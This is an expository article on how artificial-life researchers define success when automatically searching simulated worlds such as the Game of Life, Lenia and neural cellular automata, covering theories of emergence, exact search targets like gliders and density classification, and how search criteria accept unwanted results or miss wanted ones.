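# How artificial-life researchers decide what counts as success when searching for emergent behaviour

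## Simulated worlds and how they are searched

Artificial life is the study of lifelike behaviour in systems that people build, mostly computer simulations. In a typical simulation, many simple elements share a space, and each reacts to its neighbours according to a local rule. Researchers run it to see whether larger patterns form that behave in lifelike ways, such as holding together, moving, copying themselves or competing with other patterns. They call such behaviour emergent when it is not written into the local rule and is hard to predict without running the simulation.

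The rule usually has adjustable settings, so the researcher faces a whole family of worlds, called a substrate. One well-known substrate, a small one, contains 262,144 worlds, and watching each for ten seconds would take about thirty days without a break. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, also searched a substrate in which 45 numbers set the rule and 3,072 more set the starting state. Even if each of the 45 could take only two values, there would be about 35 trillion rules. Most worlds in most substrates are dull, so the researcher wants a computer to find the interesting ones, but has to specify what it should keep before knowing what the substrate contains.

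### The Game of Life

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together, step after step. Each cell's next state depends only on its present state and the states of its neighbours, and every cell follows the same rule. The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. Its cells are either live or dead, and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. The rule is short:

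- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The most famous pattern in this world is the glider, five live cells that go through a cycle of four steps:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
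# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0 the top cell and the bottom-left cell each touch only one live cell, so both die. The other three have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two dead cells touch exactly three live ones and come alive: the cell at the left end of the second row, and the cell just below the middle of the bottom three. The dead cell in the centre has five live neighbours and stays dead. That gives step 1, and the same counting gives the rest. At step 2 the shape is the original flipped across a diagonal and shifted down by one. At step 4 the original shape is back, one cell further right and one further down. The pattern moves even though the cells stay in place and only switch on and off.

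Conway picked the rule by hand, after long experiment. Martin Gardner lists Conway's three aims in *The Game of Life, Part I*. No starting pattern should have a simple proof that it grows without limit, but some patterns should appear to do so. Some simple patterns should also change for a long time before they vanish, freeze or fall into a repeating cycle. In his original *Scientific American* column of October 1970, Gardner sums up these aims as a wish for unpredictable behaviour; in the later book chapter, he writes "both interesting and unpredictable". This is a criterion of success for a simulated world, but only a person could apply it.

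Those aims did not include finding a glider. According to ConwayLife's *Glider* page, Richard Guy spotted it in the autumn of 1969, while Conway's group was tracking the debris of another pattern by hand, and called the others over to see a piece that was walking. Gardner wrote in 1970 that moving figures are extremely hard to find, and that Conway knew of only four. Yet random starting grids often produce gliders, and ConwayLife ranks the glider as the fourth most common object in Catagolue, an online census of Game of Life patterns. Gliders were hard to find because they were hard to notice without a computer display.

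The 262,144 worlds mentioned above are close variants of the Game of Life. Each world's rule specifies whether a live cell survives and whether a dead cell comes alive for each number of live neighbours from zero to eight. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2^18, or 262,144, possible rules.

### Lenia and other substrates

Chan (2019), in *Lenia*, made the Game of Life continuous. A Lenia cell can take any value from 0 to 1, its neighbourhood is a disc that may be dozens of cells across, and time advances in small steps of length Δt. The update is:

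A(x, t + Δt) = clip( A(x, t) + Δt · G(U(x, t)) ), where U = K ∗ A

A(x, t) is the value of the cell at position x and time t. K, the kernel, is a set of weights over the disc, typically heaviest along a ring around the cell. The star stands for convolution: multiply each neighbour's value by its weight and add up the results. This gives U, a weighted average of how full the cell's surroundings are. The growth function G turns U into a number between −1 and 1, which pushes the cell's value up or down, and the clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. A common choice is a bell curve:

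G(U) = 2 · exp( −(U − μ)² / 2σ² ) − 1

Growth is strongest, at +1, when U equals μ, and the width σ sets how far U can be from μ before growth turns into decay. For *Orbium*, a small disc-shaped creature that glides across the grid, Chan gives μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.016, so a cell gains value only when U is between about 0.131 and 0.169. With a time step of 0.1, a cell at 0.5 rises to 0.6 if U is 0.15 and drops to about 0.4 if U is 0.20. As in the Game of Life, a cell decays when its surroundings are too empty or too full.

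Chan recovers Conway's rule exactly by giving the cell half the weight of a neighbour and making growth positive only when U is between 0.28 and 0.42. The weights add up to 8.5, so U is 3/8.5, or 0.35, for a dead cell with three live neighbours. It is 0.29 for a live cell with two live neighbours and 0.41 for a live cell with three. Every other case falls outside that range.

In most of these worlds, either all activity dies out or it spreads until it fills the grid, as a frozen texture or a shifting network of filaments. A few support solitons, compact patterns that keep their form, often while moving. Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space*, automatically sorted more than 100,000 Lenia worlds and found the moving solitons mostly in a transition zone between the two common outcomes. Papadopoulos, Renard and colleagues (2024), in *Looking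 for Complexity at Phase Boundaries in Continuous Cellular Automata*, offer a reason. A moving soliton destroys matter behind it and rebuilds it in front, so it depends on a balance between decay and growth, and a slight change of parameters makes it die out or expand uncontrollably.

They also drew 200 random settings of a three-channel Lenia with 106 free parameters, watched the results, and judged 5.5 percent of them interesting. Drawing from a range that excluded worlds where empty space fills up by itself raised the share to 14 percent. The standard was fairly low, since any lively or colourful dynamics counted as interesting. Gliders were "extremely uncommon" in random search. Chan's catalogue of more than 400 Lenia species came largely from people guiding the search.

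One response is to change the substrate so that the dull outcomes cannot occur. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) changes Lenia's update rule so that it moves matter without creating or destroying any. A pattern therefore cannot die out or grow from a small seed to fill the grid. Random parameters mostly produce compact patterns, whereas in ordinary Lenia they mostly produce empty or sprawling ones. A researcher with thousands of compact patterns still has to decide which are worth examining.

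Three other substrates recur in this literature.

- **Boids** dates from 1987, when Craig Reynolds used it to model flocking. Bird-like objects steer by the positions and movements of those nearby, and in the version that Kumar and colleagues searched, a small neural network shared by all the birds does the steering.
- **Particle Life** scatters particles of several types over a plane, with a table that sets how strongly each type attracts or repels each other type. The table need not be symmetric, so red particles can chase green ones that flee from them.
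- **Neural cellular automata** keep the grid but use a neural network as the local rule, so that the network's weights are the parameters to search.

### The search loop

Most automated searches of such substrates are variations on one loop.

1. Choose parameters, at random to begin with. They may set the rule, the starting state or both.
2. Run a rollout: set up the starting state and apply the rule for a fixed number of steps.
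3. Measure the result.
4. Keep the world or discard it, depending on the measurement.
5. Alter the parameters of a world already kept, usually by adding small random changes.
6. Go back to step 2 with the altered parameters, until the budget runs out.

To find varied Lenia and Boids worlds, Kumar and colleagues use a program that holds a population of 8,192 parameter sets. In each round it copies 32 of them, adds random noise to the copies, runs the new worlds, and then discards the 32 members that most resemble their nearest neighbours. After 100,000 rounds it has tried 3.2 million altered worlds. Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, keep every run and store it with a short numerical description of its outcome. Their program then picks a random point in the space of descriptions, finds the stored run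 that came closest to it, and mutates that run's parameters. If a substrate is small enough, every world can be run and no mutation is needed. Kumar and colleagues ran all 262,144 Life-like worlds from 256 random starts each, about 67 million rollouts.

Steps 1 and 2 affect what a search can find. Reinke and colleagues note that when every cell of a Lenia grid starts at an independent random value, the result is mostly a pattern that spreads over the whole space, so they used small neural networks to generate smoother, more structured starting states. The length of the rollout also matters. In the Game of Life, a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle into still and blinking patterns, plus six gliders that travel away. When Gardner's column appeared, Conway had followed it for 460 steps, and nobody could tell whether it would ever settle. A program that stopped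 every run at 460 steps would classify it as permanently active.

### Selection from outside and from within

Steps 3 to 5 amount to breeding. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare this kind of search to the work of horse breeders, who choose which animals to mate because they want faster or smaller horses. Both are artificial selection, because a person sets the goal. In a computer search, the researcher expresses that goal as a fitness function, also called an objective, which is a formula that scores each outcome so that the search can favour higher scores. To get a walking robot, for instance, a researcher might score each candidate controller by how far the robot travels before it falls, and breed from those that got furthest.

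Natural selection can also take place inside a simulation, without a score. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that compete for processor time or for memory in which to write their own code. Selection happens only because some organisms copy themselves before they disappear and others do not.

In one set of experiments in Flow-Lenia, Plantec and colleagues optimised the rule's parameters for stated behaviours, such as moving in a straight line. In another, they attached some of the parameters to the matter itself, so that patterns with different rules could share a grid. When matter from two patterns arrives in the same cell, a random draw, weighted towards the larger amount, decides which pattern's parameters the cell takes on. One pattern can therefore convert another's matter and spread, though no formula rewards this.

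Researchers who rely on natural selection still need a criterion for success. They have to choose which world to run, and then decide whether anything worth calling evolution has happened in it. Plantec and colleagues concede that a system like theirs has no objective measure of how well adapted an individual is, "if there is even a notion of individual", and they used separate statistics of evolutionary activity to judge each run as a whole rather than the creatures in it.

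### Two kinds of error

A criterion can accept unwanted outcomes or miss wanted ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran into the first problem with a simple test. They called a world dead if its average activity ended up below a small threshold and living otherwise, then had a program home in on the border between dead and living worlds, where they expected to find creatures. The share of interesting worlds rose from 14 to 30.5 percent, but roughly 70 percent of the worlds the program delivered still looked dull to them. Some of these were dying slowly and happened to be near the threshold when the rollout ended. The researchers saw no way to discard such cases in advance.

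Their figures suggest that the border search also makes the other error and misses some good worlds, since 14 percent of the randomly drawn worlds looked interesting and a random draw will almost never land exactly on the border. It is hard to say how many it misses, because anyone who watches the accepted runs will notice the duds, but nobody sees the ones that the program rejected or never tried.

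Such misses can last for years. Chan mapped the parameter values at which Lenia's creatures, or solitons, exist for one kernel. The map stopped at μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.12 because no solitons were thought to exist at larger values. About seven years later, Hudcová and colleagues searched beyond those limits with a similar kernel and found new families of solitons.

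## Why an emergent behaviour is hard to specify in advance

The rule of a simulated world is written in terms of cells, neighbours and weights, but researchers search for gliders, flocks or creatures, which don't appear in the rule. A criterion for emergent behaviour has to connect these two sets of terms. Artificial-life researchers first examined this gap when they tried to agree on what "emergent" should mean.

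### Design, observation and surprise

By the late 1990s the field was using the word so freely that some of its own members feared for its reputation. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), had no definition to offer, so they proposed a test. Their model was Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which gets round the lack of a definition by relying on a human judge. A system shows emergent behaviour if it meets three conditions:

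- A designer has built it by describing local interactions between its components, in a design language.
- An observer who knows the design fully describes what the whole system does over time, in a different language, the observation language.
- The causal link between the local interactions and the overall behaviour is not obvious to this observer, who is therefore surprised.

Whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends on how hard the observer has to work to trace it back to the local rules. A moment's surprise is not enough because, according to the paper, people are easily surprised.

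Langton's ant is a clear example of emergent behaviour. The ant moves one cell at a time over a grid of black and white cells, following only two rules. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. *How Long Can The Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) says that on an all-white grid the ant's path is symmetrical for about 500 steps and then looks erratic until about step 10,000. The ant then settles into a 104-step cycle that repeats forever, carrying it further along a diagonal each time and leaving a trail of fixed width that researchers call a highway. The rules contain nothing about trails or diagonals. Simulations have produced the highway from every finite starting pattern that people have tried, but according to Etse nobody has proved that it must appear.

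Researchers disagree about whether a robot built by Luc Steels shows emergent behaviour. It has two simple behaviour systems, one that seeks walls and one that avoids obstacles, and when both run at once the robot follows walls. Steels called this emergent because the robot neither senses nor uses its distance from the wall, and an observer needs a new term to describe what it does. Ronald and colleagues accept that the robot's design and its behaviour are described in different languages, but they don't call the behaviour emergent, because anyone who knows that the robot approaches walls and avoids bumping into things can work out that it will travel alongside them. They differ from Steels only over surprise, which depends on the observer as well as the robot.

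### The mail cart and the garbage robot

In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagine an engineer with two commissions. One is for a cart that carries mail around an office by following lines on the floor. The client's wishes are vague and stated in the observation language. The cart should visit certain areas at least once a round, not get stuck, and leave people some room. The engineer turns these wishes into a track layout, which is in the design language. The engineer can tell from geometry and experience with such carts how the cart will run on a given track, so nothing unexpected should happen.

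Ronald and Sipper's earlier paper, *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, describes ordinary engineering as constant translation between the two languages. An engineer who designs a motel turns the required number of rooms into a floor plan, calculates the building's cost from the plan, and changes the plan if it costs too much. This works because the translation is reliable in both directions.

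The other commission is for a robot that clears scraps of paper and empty cans from the floor at night. The engineer uses artificial evolution to produce its controller. In tests the robot clears 72 percent of the items it finds, and the client is delighted. The engineer is amazed and cannot fully explain the result in terms of sensors, motors and control algorithms. If the client moves to a new building or wants a different disposal policy, the engineer can only evolve the robot again.

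Ronald and Sipper distinguish three grades of surprise. A mail cart should cause "unsurprise", or no surprise at all. A garbage robot causes "unsurprising surprise", because nobody can say quite how it works, but it does roughly what its makers hoped, and they come to expect being puzzled by it. "Surprising surprise" takes the observer completely aback. In their view, the uncertainty comes with wanting smart machines that do things nobody can really specify, so a designer can only say "I will recognize it when I see it".

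That remark doesn't fit their own robot well, because anyone could measure the robot's success by counting the scraps on the floor before and after, even though its method remained a mystery. It better fits an example from the earlier paper, in which a researcher uses evolution to study flocking. Ronald and Sipper point out that this researcher has no fitness function that defines the exact behaviour wanted, whereas someone evolving a bridge does. If the experiment then produces something bewildering, which may not even be flocking, the surprise is of the third grade. The most ambitious branch of artificial life hopes to create new forms of life, and success would have to involve surprises of that grade.

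A designer may be unable to explain how the local rule produces a behaviour, to measure whether the behaviour has occurred, or both. The builder of the garbage robot can measure the behaviour but can't explain it, while someone searching Lenia for unknown creatures usually can't do either.

### Behaviour that only simulation reveals

Some philosophers wanted a definition of emergence that, unlike surprise, did not vary from one observer to the next. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers properties of a whole system that consist entirely of the states and arrangement of its parts. Such a property is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the local rule and the external conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step to all the parts. In strong emergence, by contrast, the whole has causal powers that its parts cannot account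 for. Bedau finds strong emergence uncomfortably like magic and of no apparent use to science.

Bedau's main example is the R pentomino, a slow-settling pattern from the Game of Life. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. His follow-up paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, contrasts this with a rule he calls Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if at least one neighbour is alive, and live cells never die. A single live cell then grows into a square that extends by one cell on every side at each step. After t steps the square contains (2t + 1)² live cells, so we can calculate that it will have 4,004,001 after a thousand steps without running the simulation.

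Bedau does not base emergence on surprise, because surprise is subjective. Weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a short cut for deriving the R pentomino's fate, that would show the fate had never been weakly emergent. Someone who has watched the pattern a hundred times is no longer surprised by it, but its behaviour is as hard to derive as before. Even an extremely fast calculator would have to go through the steps.

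Bedau identifies weak emergence with what Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld give the example that there is no faster way to find the state of such a system after a million steps than to work through all of them.

It is hard to prove that a particular behaviour is emergent in this sense. Bedau knows of no proof for the R pentomino and relies on experience instead. A more general proof shows that no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether the world will ever settle down, because patterns in the game can act as the parts of a universal computer. Some philosophers also doubt that the definition is independent of the observer. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Wilson has objected that a notion based on what people cannot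 derive can describe only the state of their knowledge. The dispute makes little difference to someone planning a search, who has no short cut either way.

Weak emergence is too common to serve as the criterion of success, so researchers still have to say which weakly emergent properties are worth having. Bedau calls weak emergence the rule rather than the exception, and grants that countless arbitrary properties of the Game of Life probably qualify. He also describes a variant in which cells come alive or survive only with exactly two live neighbours. From almost any start, the grid fills with a churning random "slime", whose exact arrangement is also weakly emergent.

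### From a wish to a computation

These accounts of emergence suggest an argument about search, although none of them states it in this form:

1. The designer's wish is in the observation language: a creature, a flock, something lifelike.
2. An automated search can reward only what a program computes from the states of a rollout.
3. For emergent behaviour, nobody knows beforehand a reliable translation of the wish into such a computation.
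4. The criterion is therefore a guess, and may accept unwanted rollouts or miss wanted ones.

Researchers can sometimes state the behaviour they want in terms a program can check, rather than in the observation language. Bedau, for example, exactly defines a starting configuration that quickly produces a glider: within a hundred steps, a glider must appear and survive for at least twelve. A program can check this by comparing small patches of the grid with the glider's known shapes, but in general nobody can tell whether a configuration has the property without simulating it. A behaviour can therefore be very hard to predict but very easy to recognise, so weak emergence alone does not show that a behaviour is hard to specify in advance. The difficulty arises when nobody has seen the behaviour yet. Nobody could have written Bedau's definition before gliders were noticed, and a search that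 used it today would ignore every moving pattern of a different shape.

A search can reward only what it computes from states. This is consistent with Ronald and Sipper's remark that the fitness functions of evolved robots are usually in the terms of the observation language. A designer may think of the score as a reward for avoiding obstacles, but the program receives a number computed from positions or sensor readings, and evolved creatures have often raised such numbers in ways their designers never intended. Replacing the formula with a neural network that scores pictures of the rollout doesn't remove this problem, since the network also computes its score from states. A person who selects by eye doesn't have to translate the behaviour into a formula over states, but then the search is no longer automatic.

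The difficulty arises mainly because nobody can reliably tell beforehand how a world's rule will translate into behaviour, though there are exceptions. Spreading Life is one of the 262,144 Life-like worlds, and a designer can tell from its rule that nothing in it will ever glide. Other worlds become broadly predictable with a little experience. In a variant where birth and survival both require exactly three live neighbours, Bedau reports that every start quickly shrinks to a few still or blinking patterns. Predicting which patterns remain requires running it, but a researcher who wants indefinite growth can rule this world out. He stresses that people learned this regularity by watching many runs, so nobody choosing a criterion before those runs could have used it.

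Israeli and Goldenfeld pose a stronger challenge. They asked whether systems that are unpredictable in detail might be predictable in summary. They took the 256 simplest cellular automata, in which the cells form a single row, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of the cells on either side. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value that discarded some of the detail, and looked for a rule that the blocks would follow. They found one for 240 of the 256 automata.

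The automaton known as rule 146 produces a seemingly random texture, but a far simpler rule appears when its row of cells is divided into blocks of three. A block is full if all its cells are 1. Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row one step earlier, and so only from nine in a row three steps earlier. A block is therefore full exactly when it and both its neighbours were full three steps before. Under this simpler rule, any finite run of full blocks shrinks from both ends until it vanishes, and one can calculate when that will happen without a simulation.

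This weakens any claim that emergent systems are unpredictable in every respect, but it is less useful to a designer who starts with a desired behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld found their summaries by trying block sizes and groupings until one worked, and accepted whatever it described. For rule 110, which researchers have proved irreducible, one summary they found follows a rule that turns every block to 0 after a single step and keeps it there. This outcome is perfectly predictable, but they call it trivial. A designer needs to predict or measure a particular property, and the property that is tractable may have nothing to do with creatures.

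A behaviour also becomes easier to specify as people grow familiar with it. The flocking in Boids was a clear case of emergence when the model first appeared. Twelve years later, Ronald and colleagues thought it might no longer pass their test, because computer graphics had made the technique commonplace. People who know a behaviour well can usually find something to measure, such as how closely neighbouring birds agree in their heading. But that knowledge may not carry over to another system. *Sideways on the highways* (Lutfalla, 2025) presents two relatives of Langton's ant, with six and seven cell colours instead of two. Both build highways from some finite starting patterns but not from others, so anyone who had learned from the original ant to expect a highway every time would be wrong about them.

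The argument therefore holds best for behaviour that nobody has yet seen, in poorly understood worlds, where artificial-life researchers most want to search. Even there, a criterion guessed in advance may be a good one. The stronger claim that no fixed measure could ever capture open-endedness needs further argument.

### Deciding what counts as an entity

Even a designer with a clear goal, such as finding creatures that reproduce, has to decide how to tell where a creature begins and ends, because the states of a simulated world contain only cells or particles. In *A Turing test for emergence*, Boschetti and Gray adopt the view that patterns such as gliders have no particular meaning within the system and acquire one only when an observer can detect them.

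Henz and Misra, in *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Life Forms*, show how much depends on what the observer chooses to count as an entity. They imagine an artificial chemistry whose state consists of six strings: 00101, 00101, 10101, 010, 0100 and 10100. An observer who treats each string as an entity counts six, while one who treats strings with the same first three digits as a single entity counts three: the two copies of 00101, the pair 10101 and 10100, and the pair 010 and 0100. Nothing in the state favours either count, but a claim that the population is growing could depend on which one is used.

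The observer must also decide how much an entity may change between one moment and the next and still be the same entity, and how far a child may differ from its parent. If the first limit is too tight, something that persists while changing slightly looks like a series of unrelated objects. If the second is too tight, parents seem to have no offspring, and reproduction goes undetected. If both are very loose, the differences between individuals disappear, along with the evidence for natural selection. Researchers usually leave these choices to their readers' intuition, and Henz and Misra argue that automatic detection of artificial life is impossible while they do. A program that searches for reproducing creatures needs a number for each limit before the first rollout, when nobody has yet seen the creatures or how much they change.

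## Exact targets: patterns and computations defined beforehand

A glider returns to exactly its old shape, so researchers searching for gliders don't have to guess how much a pattern may change and still count as the same one, as they do when searching for reproducing creatures. They can define a few other goals just as exactly, such as a majority vote that a ring of cells should get right, or a picture that a single cell should grow into. If a search for one of these goes wrong, the reason can't be that the goal was vague.

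### Gliders and glider guns

Eppstein, in *Searching for Spaceships*, defines a spaceship as a pattern that reappears in a different place after some number of steps, p. If the pattern has moved by a displacement d, the condition is:

A(x + d, t + p) = A(x, t) for every position x, with d ≠ 0

A(x, t) is the state of the cell at position x and step t. For the glider, the period p is 4 steps and the displacement d is one cell across and one cell down.

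To check a pattern, a program places it alone on an empty grid and lists the coordinates of its live cells. After each step it makes a new list and compares it with the first, ignoring any overall shift. If they match after p steps, the shift is d. A shift of zero means that the pattern is a still life or an oscillator, which repeats in place. One match proves that the pattern will keep repeating, because the rule is the same everywhere and the rest of the grid is empty. Four steps of simulation are therefore enough to prove that a glider never stops. The test also works on shapes that nobody has seen before, unlike a detector that compares patches of the grid with the glider's known shapes.

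Eppstein's program, gfind, uses the condition to build spaceships as well as to recognise them. The user chooses p and d, and the program adds one row of cells at a time, keeping only rows that are consistent with the rule and the chosen motion. The spaceship is complete when enough empty rows follow the live ones. Brute-force trials of small patterns had found spaceships in the Game of Life at only two speeds, one cell every two steps and one cell every four. gfind searched a space of 2^126 states and found a spaceship that moves two cells every seven steps.

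The volunteers behind the Catagolue census run enormous numbers of random starts, called soups. Each soup is a 16-by-16 square of random cells on an empty plane, and a program identifies the objects it leaves behind. LifeWiki's *Catagolue/Snippet* page reports a total of more than 587 trillion soups and 553,848 types of object by June 2026. One processor core would take about 2,600 years to run that many soups at the rate of 7,200 per second given on Catagolue's *apgsearch* page. Yet the ordinary glider makes up 99.8 percent of the spaceships in the 2022 census behind LifeWiki's *List of natural spaceships*.

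Random starts are even worse at producing glider guns, which are oscillators that send out gliders. The Gosper glider gun, the first discovered, had never appeared in an asymmetric soup as of March 2025, according to LifeWiki's *Natural* page.

Researchers can also search for rules that have guns, instead of searching for guns under one rule. In *Research of Complexity in Cellular Automata through Evolutionary Algorithms*, Sapin, Bailleux and Chabrier evolved rules that support gliders, using a score that combined the presence of gliders with the number of living cells and their spread. In *Stochastic automated search methods in cellular automata*, Adamatzky, Sapin and colleagues then took one of the gliders from this line of work and looked for guns that fire it. Their rules specify a cell's next state for each of 102 arrangements of the cell and its neighbours, so there are 2^102 possible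 rules. They fixed the next states that the glider needs and evolved the rest.

The test for a gun is exact. The program isolates each pattern, runs it on an empty grid, and accepts it if it reappears in the same place with gliders around it. Nearly every rule fails this yes-or-no test equally, so it can't guide an evolutionary search towards better rules. The search therefore ranked rules by a proxy, the number of gliders that emerged from a random start multiplied by the size of the largest empty square, which favours rules that leave some of the grid clear. A million random rules produced no gun, whereas the evolutionary search found 20,383.

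By convention, that count treats two guns as different if they use different entries of the rule table. Counting by shape would give an infinite number, because one of the guns has a middle section that can be any length. The search also began with a known glider. *Game of Life on Archimedean Lattices* (2026) describes more recent evolutionary searches for guns on other grids, and their inputs came from manual experiments too.

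The spaceship test is only as strong as the symmetry of the grid. Edmond (2026), in *Gliders on Aperiodic Monotilings*, looked for gliders on two tilings that never repeat at regular intervals. A pattern that moves across such a tiling keeps meeting new surroundings, so surviving p steps proves nothing about the next p. Edmond had to use a score based on distance travelled, and the search kept finding ways to raise it without a glider:

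- When the score rewarded reaching the edge of the simulated patch, it favoured patterns that travelled just far enough to get there and would have died soon afterwards.
- A cap on the number of active cells bred thin patterns that grew slowly enough to stay under it.
- Some rules produced no traveller at all, but set off activity at the edge itself, where cells have fewer neighbours. The program counted this as distance travelled.

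The last trick worked on patches of every size. Edmond blocked it by rejecting any activity farther from the starting cells than an influence could have spread by then. The final criterion required a candidate to reach the edge of patches with radii of 48, 96, 192 and 384 rings of tiles without its peak population rising. Edmond then followed the successful gliders for a million rings. This is strong evidence, but it still establishes less than four steps do on a square grid.

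### Density classification

In density classification, a ring of black and white cells must turn entirely black if most cells started black, and entirely white if most started white. Norman Packard introduced the evolutionary version of this problem in 1988 to study how computation and adaptation relate to phase transitions. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das used it to find out whether evolution could produce coordination among cells without central control.

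Their ring had 149 cells. A cell's next colour depended on seven cells: itself and three on either side. Seven cells have 128 possible arrangements, and a rule specifies black or white for each, so there are 2^128 rules (about 3.4 × 10^38). A rule had to turn the whole ring the right colour within 298 steps, with no partial credit. The obvious rule, in which each cell adopts the majority colour among its seven, scored zero because it produces solid blocks of black and white that never change.

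The researchers did 300 runs of 100 generations each. Each run began with 100 random rules. In each generation, the program tried every rule on 100 new starting states and used the fraction it got right as its fitness. The best 20 rules survived, and offspring replaced the other 80. Each offspring combined the tables of two survivors, with about two of the 128 entries flipped at random.

In 11 runs, the best rules nearly always gave the same answer, which is right half the time. In 280 runs, the best rules expanded blocks of cells. One such rule turns the ring white unless the starting pattern contains at least seven black cells in a row, in which case that block grows until the whole ring is black. Only nine runs produced what the researchers call particle strategies, in which moving boundaries carry information around the ring.

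The researchers then tested the evolved rules on 10,000 starts made by the equivalent of coin flips, on rings of three sizes. These are typical scores:

| Strategy | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Block-expanding | 0.643 | 0.513 | 0.502 |
| Particle | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |

Block-expanding rules had scored about 0.9 during evolution, but the starts used there were easier. Their share of black cells was equally likely to be anything from none to all, so most rings had a clear majority. When a coin flip sets the colour of each cell, about two thirds of 149-cell starts have between 69 and 80 black cells. In such a close split, a long black block is weak evidence of a black majority.

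The rule does worse on larger rings because they are more likely to contain a long run of black cells. In a random start, the chance that a run of at least seven black cells begins at a given position is 1 in 256, since it takes one white cell followed by seven black ones. A ring of 149 cells therefore has about 0.6 such runs on average, while a ring of 999 has about four. The larger ring almost always contains a block for the rule to expand, whichever colour has the majority.

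The best particle rule works by comparing the sizes of regions. Mostly black stretches first turn solid black, and mostly white stretches turn solid white. The boundary stays put where black lies to the left of white, but where white lies to the left of black, a checkerboard region appears and spreads in both directions at the same speed. The checkerboard reaches the far end of the smaller neighbouring region first and cuts that region off, while the larger one goes on expanding. This process repeats with larger and larger regions until one colour is left.

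The task defined the right answer precisely but left the method open. Crutchfield and colleagues wanted coordination across the ring, but in more than nine runs in ten the score rose without it. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* describes only the contest between regions, as though the search normally produced it.

Later searches found better rules. The best rules in *Gene Expression Programming* classify about 82.5 percent of starting states correctly, more than any rule a person had written, and Crutchfield and colleagues report a best known score of about 85 percent on 149 cells. But Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state rule with a fixed neighbourhood classifies every starting state correctly on rings of every size.

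One can see why by supposing that a perfect rule exists:

1. Suppose the rule turns some ring pattern into one with more black cells. Join many copies of the pattern into a long ring, and add a solid block of one colour, just long enough to leave black outnumbered by one.
2. A perfect rule must leave an all-black or all-white ring unchanged, so it changes the solid block only near its ends. Each copy away from the block gains at least one black cell. With enough copies, black has the majority after one step.
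3. The rule must now turn the ring black, but the original ring had a white majority. A perfect rule can therefore never increase the number of black cells. With the colours swapped, the same argument shows that it can never reduce the number.
4. A rule that always preserves the number of black cells cannot turn a mixed ring into a single colour. So there is no perfect rule.

An evolutionary search could not have shown this, because its scores level off in the same way whether a perfect rule is rare or does not exist.

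Capcarrère and colleagues pointed out that rule 184, one of the 256 simplest automata, classifies every start correctly if the target is changed slightly so that the answer can take another form. Within about half as many steps as there are cells, the rule produces a checkerboard interrupted by runs of two or more adjacent black cells if black had the majority, or of white cells if white did. Rule 184 moves black cells around without changing their number, so it gets every mixed start wrong on the original test.

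### Growing a picture

Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, chose a picture and then trained a neural network as the local rule for growing it from a single cell. In the standard version, each cell holds 16 numbers. Four give its colour and opacity, and the other 12 are hidden and can be used by the cells to coordinate.

Each training round runs the automaton for 64 to 96 steps, then measures the average squared difference between the grid's visible numbers and the target picture. The program uses a standard technique called backpropagation to calculate how each weight in the network contributed to this error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The score improves gradually as the picture gets closer to the target, so the search doesn't need a separate proxy like the glider count.

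Mordvintsev and colleagues found that some patterns grew uncontrollably after the training period and others decayed, though a few were almost stable. The error compared the pattern with the target picture only between steps 64 and 96, so a rule that produces the picture briefly and then changes it can score as well as one that keeps it.

To make the picture last, the researchers changed the starting states. The program keeps a pool of grids from earlier runs and often starts from one of them instead of a single cell. A grid that already shows the picture must still show it 64 to 96 steps later. The result goes back into the pool, so training also covers older and older grids. The program regularly adds a fresh single cell to the pool so that the network can still grow the picture. To train regrowth, it also erases circular patches from some grids before running them.

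Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, compared the three kinds of training on pictures of a flower and a heart, with ten models of each kind. All 30 models passed the same test of accuracy at step 96. In this table the errors are medians for the flower, and repair is the average reduction in the error that damage to the flower had caused:

| Training | Error at step 96 | Error at step 4,096 | Models still on target at step 4,096 | Repair |
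|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | 0.000066 | 0.26 | 2 of 10 | −46% |
| Persistence | 0.00011 | 0.00065 | 10 of 10 | −7% |
| Regrowth | 0.00043 | 0.0007 | 10 of 10 | +85% |

The growth-only models fall apart, but they had the lowest error at step 96 for both the heart and the flower. Anyone choosing a model by that error would have picked one of them.

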